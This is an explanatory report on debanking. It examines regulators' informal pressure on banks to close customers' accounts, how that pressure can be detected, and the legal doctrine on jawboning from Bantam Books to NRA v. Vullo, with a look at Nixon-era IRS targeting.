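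The banks have mostly agreed with their regulator in public. JPMorgan said that its policies forbid political and religious discrimination and that it had improved its practices. It also agreed with the administration that years of regulatory scrutiny had made the industry too cautious. The other banks referred Brown to their trade group, the Bank Policy Institute, which backed the shift to focusing on material financial risk. Earlier, the banks had defended their restrictions as responses to regulators' pressure, financial crime and ordinary risk. Their agreement is weak evidence that the policy is fair, since a bank with applications before the OCC has little to gain from calling the OCC's review political.

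Outside experts quoted in Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump's fingerprints on OCC's 'debanking' report* (2026) were blunter, seeing political motives in the review and calling reputation risk "very real". Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, points out that after First Republic Bank failed in 2023, the FDIC's inspector general recommended closer monitoring of reputation risk at large banks. If reputation can contribute to a bank's failure, a bank that considers it isn't necessarily acting for political reasons. The OCC makes the opposite point about anti-money-laundering checks, which can justify refusing service but can also be a pretext for it.

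Supporters of the order worry that it may not last. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues in *RECAP* (2025) that Congress should write the order into law so that no later administration can reverse it. A later president could also keep the order's procedures but change which customers it protects. The OCC would still weigh banks' treatment of customers when reviewing merger applications, but an administration hostile to coal could look for banks that had treated wind farms unfairly.

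On the evidence so far, the order has redirected official pressure on banks. No one has proven that supervisors apply the new pressure to benefit the administration's friends. No published case involves an OCC official pressing a bank to keep or take back a particular customer, and Bank of America may have approached the prison company without prompting.

### What would settle the question

The most telling evidence would be what the OCC does for customers whom the administration dislikes. Capital One is a natural test because it turned away both abortion-rights groups and a gun-rights organisation. If the OCC demands the same remedy for both, that would be strong evidence of fair enforcement. The agency could also publish how many of the nearly 100,000 complaints concerned political or religious treatment, which side the complainants were on and how the complaints were resolved. A difference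 in how the OCC resolved similar complaints from each side would be hard to dismiss. A lopsided total would prove little by itself, since conservatives may have had more to complain about.

Merger and branch decisions would be better evidence of political pressure than speeches. Suppose two banks of similar size and financial strength each apply to merge with a rival. One has dropped a coal company as a customer and the other a solar company, for equally weak reasons. If regulators quickly approved the bank that dropped the solar company but questioned the other for a year, that would suggest favouritism. Those questions would mostly be confidential. The OCC and the FDIC took comments until 5 October 2026 on their proposals to loosen the secrecy rules, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026), but the OCC's version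 would still largely prevent customers and the public from seeing supervisory feedback.

The OCC also holds the records of what its examiners told the nine banks from 2020 on. If examiners criticised a bank for its ties to gun makers or crypto firms shortly before it adopted a restriction, the agency would share the blame. If the records contain no such criticism, the banks' defence that regulators pushed them into the restrictions would look much weaker.

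Lawyers are telling banks to prepare for questions. Advice published on LexBlog recommends that banks adjust their policies to the OCC's guidance and keep a detailed written reason on file for every account they close. These records will help honest banks defend themselves, but careful banks will also learn to write down reasons that no examiner could fault, whatever the real reason was.

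## How can one tell whether a regulator or the bank itself closed an account?

A bank's managers decide to close an account, but an official may have given them the reason. Customers usually can't tell whether this happened, and researchers rarely can either. The answer matters because limits on examiners would help only customers whose banks acted under pressure.

### Seven possible causes

Suppose again that a bank closes a fireworks retailer's account. At least seven things could have led to it.

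| Cause | What happened | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit request | An official told the bank to drop the retailer | A letter, an email or a note of the call |
| Hint | An examiner asked why the bank wanted the fireworks trade | Notes or testimony from people at the meeting |
| Guess | No official mentioned fireworks, but managers expected an objection | Internal messages about what examiners might think |
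| Money-laundering compliance cost | Checking the retailer's cash deposits cost more than the account earned | The bank's costs with and without the checks |
| Low profit | The retailer kept a small balance and often overdrew it | Account records |
| Outside pressure | Investors or activists objected to fireworks | Their letters, and minutes of the bank's discussions |
| Staff dislike | A manager disapproved of the retailer | Internal messages, or better treatment of similar customers |

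These causes often combine. Suppose an account brings in $900 a year and costs $500 to run, and the checks required by law cost another $600. The bank loses $200 a year, so it closes the account. Without the checks, it would have made $400. But even with them, it would have kept a retailer's account that had the same costs and brought in $1,200. The closure depended on both the legal duty and the low income, so neither is the sole cause.

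A more useful test is whether the bank would have kept the account without the official pressure. Even this test can fail if an examiner hinted that the bank should drop the retailer and the manager already wanted to. The bank would have closed the account without the hint, but the hint was still improper.

### Why outsiders cannot see the cause

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later amendments, a bank must report suspicious transactions to the government in a suspicious activity report (SAR). The bank may not show the customer the report or even confirm that it exists. According to *Understanding Debanking* (Anthony 2026), a study for the libertarian Cato Institute, one of the most common reasons for filing a SAR is a transaction just under $10,000. Banks must report cash transactions above that amount, so a slightly smaller one may look like an attempt to avoid the requirement. A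 shop that deposits its weekly cash takings of $9,500 could therefore lose its account and never learn why.

The rules on confidential supervisory information also keep examiners' remarks secret, so banks explain very little in their closing letters. Anthony describes a customer whose bank cited "unexpected activity" and refused to elaborate. But a vague letter is not evidence of a secret report or a regulator's remark, because a bank that disliked a customer could send the same letter to avoid an argument.

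Banks also have an interest in blaming their regulators. Doing so avoids a quarrel with the customer, and outsiders can't check the claim because supervisory communications are confidential. But a bank that is waiting for regulators to approve a merger has an interest in not blaming them. Customers, in turn, may be reluctant to blame banks. Nathan McCauley, the head of Anchorage Digital, told senators in February 2025 that dozens of banks had turned the company away, but he would not name them and called them "the victims". He may well have believed this, but Anchorage still needed banks and had little to gain by accusing them.

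### Documents and interviews

Internal documents are usually the best evidence, because people wrote them at the time and mostly did not expect outsiders to read them. The FDIC's emails about payday lenders and PNC's messages about a media company's owners revealed attitudes that no closing letter would have mentioned. But a telephone call may leave no record, and investigators choose which messages to quote. A message can also prove that an employee disliked a customer without proving that the dislike caused the closure.

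Interviews can recover what people said, but the answers depend on memory and on who is asking. The executives who spoke to the FDIC's auditors in 2015 ran banks that the FDIC still supervised, so they had a reason to play down any pressure. An executive testifying to a congressional committee already angry with regulators has a reason to exaggerate the pressure.

### What complaints can and cannot show

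Staff for Elizabeth Warren (2025), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, searched the consumer bureau's database and found 11,955 complaints over three years from people who said that a bank had wrongly closed their account or refused to open one. More than half were about Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and Citigroup. The Spokesman-Review reported more than 8,000 complaints about closures, so the larger number probably includes refused applications.

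Warren presented the count as evidence about those banks' practices, but the four are also the country's biggest banks, as Banking Dive pointed out. If they held half of all accounts, they would receive about half of all complaints even while treating customers no worse than other banks. A fair comparison would use complaints per million accounts.

Reuters reviewed 8,361 complaints about account closures and found that only 35, about 0.4 per cent, contained the words "politics", "religion", "conservative" or "Christian". Anthony concludes from this that political and religious debanking are almost nonexistent. The search is too narrow to support that conclusion. It would miss a complaint that mentioned a mosque, a gun shop or Donald Trump, as well as customers whose banks dropped them over politics without saying so. Some of the 35 complainants may also have been wrong about why their accounts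 were closed.

Complaints are even less useful for detecting pressure from regulators, because customers hardly ever learn of it. Complaint data will therefore make banks look responsible whether or not they were.

### Asking the banks

Researchers can survey the people who made the decisions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, sent questionnaires to 406 banks for its report *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018), including all 115 that operated near the Mexican border. The report examined "derisking", in which banks limit services or drop customers to avoid trouble with regulators over money laundering.

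An estimated 80 per cent of border banks closed accounts because of money-laundering risk between 2014 and 2016. Of those banks, 93 per cent cited suspicious activity reports (SARs), 80 per cent cited customers who had not answered questions adequately, and 68 per cent cited the reputational risk posed by a type of customer. About 80 per cent of border banks said they had limited or refused accounts for some high-risk customers because those customers drew more attention from regulators.

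The last answer is good evidence that banks think about regulators when they choose customers, but not that an examiner had mentioned those customers. Banks could also give several reasons, so the percentages don't show how many accounts they closed for each one. The weighted response rate was only 46.5 per cent, and the banks that didn't answer may have behaved differently.

One bank's policy can account for most of the closures in a survey. Forty-four banks told GAO that they had closed 40,297 personal accounts outside the border region in 2016 because of money-laundering risk. One very large bank closed 33,174 of them, or 82 per cent.

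Banks also respond differently to the same law. Of the 19 border banks GAO interviewed, three generally closed an account automatically after a set number of suspicious activity reports, ranging from one to four. Two others used the number of reports only to trigger a review. A customer with two reports might therefore lose an account at one bank and keep it at another.

### Comparing banks under different regulators

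Researchers can compare what banks did instead of relying on anyone's stated reasons. One method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in a group that faced pressure with the change in a group that did not. Suppose two regulators, North and South, each supervise many similar banks, and North starts discouraging fireworks accounts. The table shows invented figures for the share of fireworks accounts that the banks closed.

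| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks under North | 4% | 9% | +5 points |
| Banks under South | 3% | 4% | +1 point |

The estimated effect of North's pressure is (9 − 4) − (4 − 3) = 4 percentage points. South's one-point rise represents the change that would have happened anyway, such as from a bad year for the fireworks trade. The estimate is valid only if closure rates at the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Data from several earlier years can make that assumption more believable but can't prove it.

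Now suppose that South's banks hear about North's campaign and expect their own regulator to follow, so they close 7 per cent of their fireworks accounts instead of 4. The estimate falls to (9 − 4) − (7 − 3) = 1 point, even though North's campaign caused four points of closures at its own banks and three at South's.

Anticipation can also make the estimate too high. If South's banks had heard rumours a year earlier, they might have closed 6 per cent of the accounts in the first year and 4 per cent in the second. The estimate would then be (9 − 4) − (4 − 6) = 7 points, nearly double the true effect on North's banks.

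Even a sound estimate would not show why a bank closed a particular account. About four of every nine accounts that North's banks closed would have stayed open without the campaign, but nobody could tell which ones. The estimate also would not show whether North's examiners had made demands or hinted at what they wanted.

### The few econometric studies

Little research of this kind exists. The most relevant paper, *Defunding Controversial Industries* (Sachdeva, Silva and colleagues, 2024), uses confidential Federal Reserve data to study Operation Choke Point. It compares 11 large banking groups that it classes as targets with other large banks. The sample covers 5,670 firms in industries on the FDIC's list, such as tobacco, pharmaceuticals and firearms, and loans of more than $1 million between 2012 and 2016.

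After the operation reached them, the targeted banks cut their credit to these firms by about 4.6 per cent relative to other banks. Credit fell by 9.5 per cent for firms with less than $250 million in assets, with no measurable fall for larger ones. For a firm that had borrowed only from targeted banks, the chance of losing a lending relationship with one of them in a given quarter rose by 4.5 percentage points. Measured against the targeted banks' average of 2.4 per cent, the rate nearly tripled. Sachdeva and colleagues report a 94 per cent increase because they divide by 4.8 per cent, the average for all banks.

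As the OCC noted when it cited this study, most firms found similar credit elsewhere, and their profits and investment did not change measurably, though total credit fell modestly for smaller firms with heavy debts. The other banks became 4.2 percentage points less likely to end relationships with these firms. One would expect the opposite if fear had spread to those banks after a newspaper made the operation public in August 2013. But if they were taking over the business, part of the 4.6 per cent gap comes from their growth, and the comparison overstates how much the targeted banks cut.

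The harder problem is identifying the targeted banks. The Justice Department's list is redacted, so the study relies mainly on an economist's expert report from the payday lenders' lawsuit against the FDIC. The economist dated each bank's targeting from when the bank allegedly began cutting off "high-risk" businesses. The study therefore partly selects banks for the behaviour it measures, so a bank that acted for its own reasons could count as a target. Sachdeva and colleagues found no significant differences between targeted and other banks before the targeting dates, and no effect when they assigned the dates at random. These checks make coincidence less likely, but they do not show that a subpoena or an examiner caused the cuts.

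The study also leaves out payday lenders, the industry for which the documents show the clearest pressure, and it does not cover deposit accounts or payment processing. Its results suggest that the operation affected other industries, where the FDIC's auditors had found no pressure on banks to refuse merchants. Both findings can be right, since the auditors examined a different and much smaller set of banks, and a large bank might have dropped tobacco sellers because it guessed that regulators wanted it to.

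Other studies concern the cost of money-laundering rules. In *The Weight of Compliance*, Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume (2026) call the research on enforcement "relatively scant". They examined what happened after enforcement tightened in late 2012, when HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion. Small banks shrank and large ones expanded in counties the government had designated as drug-trafficking areas, compared with other counties. The total number of branches stayed stable, and total lending to small firms did not detectably change.

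The cost of compliance is a likely explanation. It equalled 0.83 per cent of assets at small banks and 0.08 per cent at large ones, according to a survey by LexisNexis, which sells compliance products. But Ağca and colleagues measured branches and loans, so their results don't show how many customers lost accounts.

GAO had earlier found that drug-trafficking counties were about 11 percentage points more likely to lose a branch in a given year. The result was no longer statistically significant once GAO controlled for county characteristics that don't change over time, so something else about those counties may explain it. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) found that stronger money-laundering policies reduced trade between countries by 4 per cent on average, a finding even less directly related to account closures.

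### Nigel Farage and Coutts

Coutts, a British private bank owned by NatWest, decided to close the accounts of the politician Nigel Farage, who made the dispute public in the summer of 2023. The BBC reported that he no longer met the bank's wealth requirement. Farage then used data protection law to obtain the bank's internal papers, which showed that a committee had also discussed his political views and judged them at odds with the bank's values. NatWest's chief executive, Alison Rose, resigned after admitting that she had discussed the account with a BBC journalist.

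The law firm Travers Smith, which NatWest hired to review the case, concluded that the closure was lawful and mainly commercial, because Coutts was losing money on the relationship. It accepted that Farage's views had been a supporting factor. Farage rejected the review as a whitewash. The file showed that the bank had considered both money and politics, but not how much weight it gave each.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British banks' conduct, then asked 34 banks and payment firms about closures between July 2022 and June 2023. It reported in September 2023 that no firm had closed an account primarily because of the customer's political views. But the firms had supplied their own reasons at short notice, and the FCA said it needed to do more work to verify them. The finding also doesn't rule out closures in which politics was a secondary reason.

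Britain later changed its notice rules. For contracts made from 28 April 2026, providers must generally give 90 days' notice instead of two months and explain the closure in enough detail for the customer to understand it. There are exceptions, including for suspected serious crime. The rules should help customers challenge mistakes, but a bank with several reasons for closing an account can still give only the one that is easiest to defend.

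### Does most debanking begin with government?

Anthony sorts account closures into governmental, operational, political and religious cases, and finds that most are governmental. American Banker's *Cato report says administration misdiagnosed debanking* points out that this conflicts with the White House's emphasis on political and religious bias.

Anthony's finding depends heavily on how he defines the categories. He attributes a closure to government if an official asked for it or if anti-money-laundering rules made the customer too costly or risky to keep. Suppose that, of 100 closures, 10 followed an official's request or hint, 45 resulted from the cost and risk of anti-money-laundering rules, 40 from unpaid fees or low profits, and 5 from staff dislike. Anthony's definition would attribute 55 of them to government, but that number would fall to 10 if the definition required an official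 to have said something about the customer or the industry.

A single "governmental" category makes secret requests from regulators look as common as rules that make accounts costly to keep. Congress can fix a costly rule by changing it in public, but a secret request is an abuse that someone first has to discover. There is still a case for the broad definition, because the customer loses the account either way. *Debanked* (2024), from the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), a free-market think tank in London, similarly blames governments for making banks act as crime fighters.

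Anthony also doesn't say how many cases make up his "majority", and some of his classifications are guesses. Banks reportedly closed more than 300 accounts linked to the Trump Organization after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. He thinks the government was probably behind the closures, because Trump and his associates faced investigations and banks did not want to end up "on the wrong side of the law". That is plausible, but he cites no request from an official, and bad publicity or dislike of Trump would explain them equally well.

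He is more convincing about Indigenous Advance Ministries, a Christian charity that said Bank of America had dropped it over religion. The charity had not told the bank that one of its accounts served a debt-collection agency in Uganda. This weakens the religious explanation, but it doesn't show whether the bank was worried about regulators or didn't want such a customer.

Democrats put more of the blame on banks. At the February 2025 Senate hearing, they said overdraft and other fees were driving people out of banking, while Republicans accused regulators of pressuring banks, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Senators examine role of regulation in ‘debanking’* (2025). In a letter to President Trump the day before, Warren cited research linking overdraft practices to tens of millions of past closures. Other banks may then refuse these customers because they appear on shared screening lists.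 Warren also argued that banks may apply money-laundering law in a "sloppy and overbroad manner" to save money, partly by relying on outside companies' algorithms.

If the overdraft research is right, the government cannot have caused most account closures overall. Anthony himself says that closures over unpaid fees and repeated overdrafts are probably more common than the operational cases that make headlines. His "majority" can therefore only make sense as a majority of publicised disputes, since newspapers seldom cover closures over overdrafts.

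The two sides disagree less about money-laundering rules than one would expect from their labels. Warren asked the Treasury to improve examiners' training because banks may close accounts when they don't know how examiners will judge them. Anthony accepts that complying with the rules is partly a matter of business strategy. GAO's interviews with banks support both points, because the law made suspicious activity reports costly and each bank chose how many it would tolerate.

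An investigator with access to the confidential records could get a much better measure of how often banks closed accounts because of official pressure. The investigator could draw a random sample of closed accounts, read the suspicious activity reports, examination reports and internal messages related to each, and compare them with similar accounts that stayed open. This method would miss pressure that an examiner applied in conversation and nobody wrote down.

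## When is informal government pressure unlawful in the United States?

"Jawboning" is lawyers' term for informal government pressure on a private firm to act against a third party or against speech. Some jawboning is legal, because American officials are free to argue, criticise and plead, in public or in private. Proof that an official pressed a bank to drop a customer therefore does not by itself show that the official broke the law.

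A customer who has lost a bank account because of government pressure has two main constitutional arguments. If officials wanted to punish the customer's speech, the pressure may violate the First Amendment. A payday lender or fireworks retailer usually can't make this argument, because officials object to its business rather than its opinions. Such a company has to rely on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the federal government from taking away liberty or property without due process of law.

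### Advice from a commission that could not ban books

The leading free speech case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). As the Supreme Court recounted in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), a Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor official notices listing publications it considered bad for young people's morals. The commission mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions, said that the police had the lists, and added that cooperation would make a referral unnecessary. A police officer then checked on the distributor. The distributor stopped circulating the books, and their publishers sued.

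The commission had no power to ban a book or fine anyone, and it said it was only giving advice. The Court ruled that the distributor had not complied voluntarily and that the commission had violated the publishers' rights. But the Court said that officials could consult informally with people suspected of breaking a valid law if the purpose was genuinely to help them obey it, and much bank supervision is consultation of this kind.

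Later decisions depended on the details of each case. In *Okwedy v. Molinari*, as summarised in the Second Circuit's *Nat'l Rifle Ass'n of Am. v. Vullo* (2025), a New York borough president wrote to a billboard company about a church's controversial sign. He made no open threat, but he used official letterhead, told the company to contact his legal counsel, and mentioned the "substantial economic benefits" it got from its billboards in the borough. The appeals court found that this could amount to an implicit threat.

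Courts disagreed about how strong a threat had to be. *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (Lakier, 2026) describes two approaches, one focused on what the official intended and the other on how much force the official used. The Ninth Circuit took the second approach and required threats that "overwhelm the private party". Almost any bank would drop a customer worth $40,000 a year under weaker pressure than that.

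### The regulator, the insurers and the NRA

In *Vullo*, the pressure came from Maria Vullo, who ran New York's Department of Financial Services, the state's supervisor of banks and insurers. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, offered its members insurance through companies that the department regulated. One policy, Carry Guard, broke New York law by covering even intentional criminal acts with a gun, and the NRA promoted it without a licence. The NRA conceded that the insurance was illegal. The account that follows comes mostly from its complaint.

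Vullo began investigating in October 2017, and the companies behind Carry Guard suspended it within weeks. On 14 February 2018 a gunman murdered 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, and businesses began cutting ties with the NRA. On 25 February the chairman of Lockton, which administered the policies, called the NRA to say that his company would cut ties too because it feared losing its New York licence.

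Two days later Vullo met privately with executives of Lloyd's, the London insurance market. She allegedly told them that she wanted to use her powers to weaken the NRA. She also raised technical violations unrelated to the NRA, in a line of insurance where bar associations and other groups offered similar policies. She allegedly said she would be "less interested" in pursuing these violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed to stop writing firearm-related policies and to scale back its NRA business.

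On 19 April Vullo sent public guidance letters to insurers and financial institutions. She encouraged them to review their dealings with the NRA and similar groups, consider the "reputational risks" and take "prompt actions". In a press release the same day, she urged banks and insurers to join the companies that had already ended their arrangements with the NRA. In early May Lockton settled with the department for $7 million and the insurer Chubb settled for $1.3 million. Both also agreed not to offer NRA-endorsed insurance programmes, even lawful ones. Lloyd's settled in December for $5 million.

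### What courts look for

Under the test the Supreme Court applied, the plaintiff must plausibly allege conduct that someone could reasonably understand, in context, as a threat of adverse government action meant to punish or suppress the plaintiff's speech. Courts commonly weigh the official's words and tone, the official's authority over the recipient, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official referred to adverse consequences. No single factor is decisive. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately to warn lower courts against treating these factors as more than a guide.

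The appeals court had read the guidance letters by themselves and found them even-handed. The Supreme Court read them together with the Lloyd's meeting, where Vullo, who could investigate and fine the company, had allegedly offered to overlook violations. An offer of leniency can be as coercive as a threat, because a company that refuses it faces the penalty. Vullo could pursue the insurers' real violations, but not in order to punish the NRA for its advocacy.

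All nine justices agreed, probably because they had little to decide. Vullo had sought dismissal before any evidence came in, so the Court had to assume the allegations were true, as The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) stresses. Both sides accepted *Bantam Books* as the right framework, and the Biden administration's lawyers also asked the Court to set aside the ruling in Vullo's favor. Vullo's lawyer denied the allegations about Lloyd's and defended letters to an industry as routine tools, according to the ABA Journal.

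Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in her concurrence that coercion alone cannot violate the First Amendment, because all law enforcement coerces people. She thought the NRA's case might fit better as retaliation, in which an official punishes someone for past speech. The NRA would then have to show that its advocacy was a substantial or motivating reason for Vullo's actions. Vullo could respond that she would have done the same anyway, which could be a strong defense given the real violations on record.

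### Winning the principle and losing the case

The NRA's allegations never went to trial. On 17 July 2025 the Second Circuit ruled that Vullo had qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was "clearly established" at the time. In the earlier cases, officials had pressured speakers or companies that carried speech, such as booksellers and billboard owners, whereas insurers do not spread the NRA's message. The court held that before the Supreme Court's 2024 decision, no precedent had made it clear that pressuring companies that do not carry a customer's speech to drop that customer could violate the customer's rights. It added that it could not expect a regulator to have answered the question correctly in 2018 when the court itself got it wrong in 2022.

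On 23 February 2026, the Supreme Court declined the NRA's request to review the immunity ruling, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. The Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court declines to take up NRA free speech case* reports that the Court gave no explanation. Other immunities had already ended the rest of the case. The Eleventh Amendment, which shields states from most suits in federal court, had ended the claims against the department and Governor Andrew Cuomo, and absolute immunity had ended a claim that Vullo enforced the law selectively.

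A state regulator who repeated the alleged scheme would now find it much harder to claim immunity, because the 2024 decision supplies the precedent that was missing. Courts have already cited it in cases about speakers with different political views, according to Bloomberg Government's opinion piece *The Supreme Court's Free Speech Warning in NRA Case Matters Now*. But a regulator who used different methods could still argue that no earlier case was close enough. Federal examiners face even less risk from damages suits, because the Supreme Court refused in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) to allow such suits against federal officers for First Amendment retaliation. Someone pressured by a federal agency would normally ask a court to order the agency to stop.

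### Proving that the government caused the loss

To get such an order, a plaintiff needs standing, which means an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five social media users alleged that federal officials had pressured platforms to suppress posts, many of them about Covid-19. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 on 26 June 2024 that the plaintiffs lacked standing to seek an injunction, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murthy v. Missouri*.

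Howe reports in *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation* that Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw no "concrete link" between the officials' conduct and the restrictions on the plaintiffs' posts. The platforms had their own reasons for removing posts. The National Constitution Center quotes Barrett's objection that there were no "causation findings with respect to any discrete instance of content moderation". The plaintiffs also had to show that the pressure was likely to harm them again. According to the National Review, the three dissenting justices thought at least one plaintiff had a good enough case.

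This reasoning is a serious obstacle for bank customers, because banks also close accounts for their own reasons. In the invented example, a regulator's campaign caused about four of every nine closures of fireworks retailers' accounts. Based on statistics alone, each retailer would have a 44 per cent chance of having lost its account because of the campaign. Civil plaintiffs must usually show that their version is more likely than not to be true, so every retailer could lose even though the regulator had caused nearly half the closures. Each would need evidence about its own account, such as an examiner's note.

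According to the Missouri Attorney General's *Consent Decree* (2026), the *Murthy* plaintiffs based their first complaint on officials' public statements, and the trial court then let them demand documents. The NRA had public letters and a telephone call from a worried business partner. A bank's customer seldom has such evidence, because the secrecy rules forbid the bank to pass on what an examiner said. Without some evidence of pressure, the customer may not get far enough in court to demand the records that would prove it.

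*Murthy* ended in a settlement in March 2026, after the administration changed. The surgeon general and two agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, agreed not to coerce five platforms into removing protected speech. The agreement protects only the plaintiffs and lasts ten years, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026). Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, told the paper that it was still a victory of sorts. The settlement does not change the Supreme Court's rule on standing.

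### The payday lenders' lawsuit

Payday lenders tried the other constitutional argument. In June 2014, their trade association and one lender, Advance America, sued the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the OCC over Operation Choke Point. They alleged "backroom regulatory pressure", as quoted by Orrick, on banks to drop all payday lenders.

Their first claims were under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law for challenging federal agencies. It generally allows a court to review only "final agency action", which means roughly that the agency has finished deciding and its decision has legal consequences. In September 2015 the judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the regulators' guidance did not qualify and dismissed those claims, JD Supra reports. A court is less likely to have a decision it can overturn when the pressure is less formal. An examiner's remark would be even harder to review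 than the guidance, because it doesn't commit the agency to anything in writing.

The lenders' due process claim survived. It rested on the "stigma-plus" doctrine, which requires a plaintiff to show that the government both damaged their reputation and took away a legal right or status. The lenders argued that regulators had branded them as disreputable and so deprived them of bank accounts and their chosen line of business.

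On 23 February 2017 Kessler refused to order the regulators to stop while the case continued, because she found that the lenders were unlikely to win. Losing some accounts did not count as a loss of legal status. A lender had to be "effectively cut off from the banking system" or broadly shut out of payday lending. On this reasoning, a lender that had lost 14 of its 20 bank accounts and paid much higher fees on the other six would not yet have suffered the necessary injury, and it might be bankrupt by the time it had.

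Kessler eased this problem a little in *Advance America v. FDIC*, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided in July 2017. The regulators showed that the lenders still had banks and were quite profitable. The lenders replied that they would be cut off if the pressure continued, and Kessler found this plausible, "though just barely". She also rejected the argument that the lenders could simply enter another business, writing that a lawyer driven out of practice would take little comfort from knowing that McDonald's was hiring. She let the case proceed.

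Even if the lenders had won, they might have gained little. The regulators argued that the only remedy was a "name-clearing hearing", at which the lenders could rebut what officials had said about them. Kessler was willing to consider other remedies but did not decide which. The lenders settled in May 2019, and no court ruled on whether the pressure had violated their rights.

### A sigh, a letter and a phone call

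Suppose a bank's customer is an association that campaigns against fireworks bans, so free speech is at stake. An examiner reviewing the association's file reads its name aloud and sighs, and the bank's managers then close the account.

The association would almost certainly lose, because the examiner mentioned no consequence and a sigh can express boredom as well as disapproval. The examiner has authority over the bank, and the managers may have taken the sigh as a warning and been quite rational to act on it, but that would not make the sigh unlawful. The outcome could change if the head of the agency had told the bank's directors a week earlier that she meant to put the association out of business, because a court would then have to consider the two events together.

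Now suppose the examiner sends the bank a letter saying that the association's file lacks a date beside one signature, which is a real but trivial violation. If the examiner asks only for the date, the letter is ordinary supervision. The association might still argue retaliation if the examiner had passed over the same gap in 40 other files, but the agency could reply that the examiner had noticed only this one. If the examiner offers to drop the matter in return for the bank agreeing to "reconsider the relationship", the letter looks much like Vullo's alleged offer to Lloyd's, and the missing date is no defence, although the association would have difficulty getting hold of the letter.

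The phone call is the clearest violation, provided someone can prove what was said. A senior official calls the bank's president, asks whether the bank still serves "those fireworks people", complains about the association's campaign and mentions that the bank's merger application is awaiting her decision. She has direct power over an approval the bank badly wants. As in *Okwedy*, she has mentioned the benefit without openly threatening to withhold it. If the bank closes the association's account the next morning, its reaction supports the claim. The call would probably be lawful if she had discussed the merger at length and mentioned the association only because its deposits were unusually large.

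But the president is the only witness and has a strong reason to keep quiet until the merger goes through. The association might also find that the bank had complained about its overdrafts for months, which would make causation hard to prove.

If an official made the same call about an ordinary fireworks shop because she disliked its products, not its opinions, the shop would have no free speech claim. For a due process claim, it would have to show that it had lost access to banking generally, so the claim would probably fail if another bank took it on within a week, however improper the call was. The OCC and the FDIC now forbid their staff to encourage such a closure over reputation risk, so the official might be breaking her agency's own rule. But the shop would still need evidence of the call and a way to bring the matter to court.

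### Would a stricter test silence officials?

Vullo argued that a ruling for the NRA would stifle officials' speech and hamper enforcement. The internet law scholar Daphne Keller, quoted by Lakier, makes a broader version of this argument about social media. She says voters elect politicians to advance their policies, so it would be undemocratic if politicians could no longer voice those policies once in office. Harsh public criticism can also make powerful companies answer to public concerns. Officials who fear that a court will treat every angry sentence as a threat may say less, even when the public would benefit from hearing more.

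The Supreme Court said that officials remain free to condemn views they dislike, and that voters are the main check on what they say. But voters cannot judge a threat made in private. Lakier thinks the ruling goes further than it appears to, and bars officials from ever deliberately using threats or promises to get around the First Amendment, however small the threat and whether or not it works. Courts would then no longer need to ask whether a threat was strong enough to "overwhelm" a company. Lakier concedes that lower courts may not read the opinion this way, because the justices focused on the facts and did not expressly reject the narrower precedents.

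*The Jawboning Cases End with a Bang Disguised by a Whimper*, published by the Cato Institute, proposes a more explicit test with three elements: the threat, the official's legal authority to make it and the official's power to carry it out. The test would probably not restrict most political speeches, since a senator who berates a bank on television usually can't do much to it alone. It would restrict supervisors the most because they have extensive power over banks.

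The concern that lawsuits will silence officials is more persuasive for elected politicians than for bank examiners, who rarely need to comment on a customer's opinions to do their job. The difficult case is an examiner who suspects that an advocacy group's treasurer is stealing from it but hesitates to warn the bank for fear of being sued. The existing tests should protect that warning, because its purpose is to prevent theft and the examiner would give it about any customer. Examiners currently have little reason to fear a lawsuit anyway, because it is hard for a customer to discover the pressure, prove that it caused the account closure and overcome immunity.

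## What does the political use of tax scrutiny show about confidential powers?

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes in the United States, has a power over taxpayers much like a supervisor's power over a bank. It chooses whose records to examine, works confidentially and can burden taxpayers without proving anything, because an audit takes time and money even when it finds no fault. The Kennedy and Nixon White Houses both directed its scrutiny at their political opponents. After Watergate, Congress obtained memos, tapes and tax files, so there is evidence of both what officials wanted and what the IRS did, whereas few debanking cases have evidence of both intentions and actions.

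### What the Nixon White House asked for

In August 1971 John Dean, the White House counsel, wrote a memo on how to use the federal government against the administration's political enemies. He suggested picking no more than ten targets, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Statement of Information* (1974), which sets out the evidence staff gathered for Nixon's impeachment inquiry. The next month another aide, Charles Colson, sent Dean 20 names, 11 of them marked.

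These and other names became famous as the "enemies list" after Dean told the Senate about them in June 1973. H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, testified that aides used such lists to decide whom not to invite to the White House. He had good reason to make the lists sound harmless, but congressional staff found no evidence that the list of 216 opponents in Dean's testimony ever reached the IRS.

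On 11 September 1972, eight weeks before the presidential election, Dean gave the IRS commissioner, Johnnie Walters, a different list, which named staff and donors of George McGovern, Nixon's Democratic opponent. Dean asked the IRS to investigate them and hoped it could do so without causing "ripples". Walters replied that this would make Watergate look like a "Sunday school picnic". Two days later the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, told Walters to do nothing, and Walters put the list in his safe. Dean telephoned on 25 September to ask whether the IRS could investigate 50 to 70 of the names, but Walters and Shultz again did nothing.

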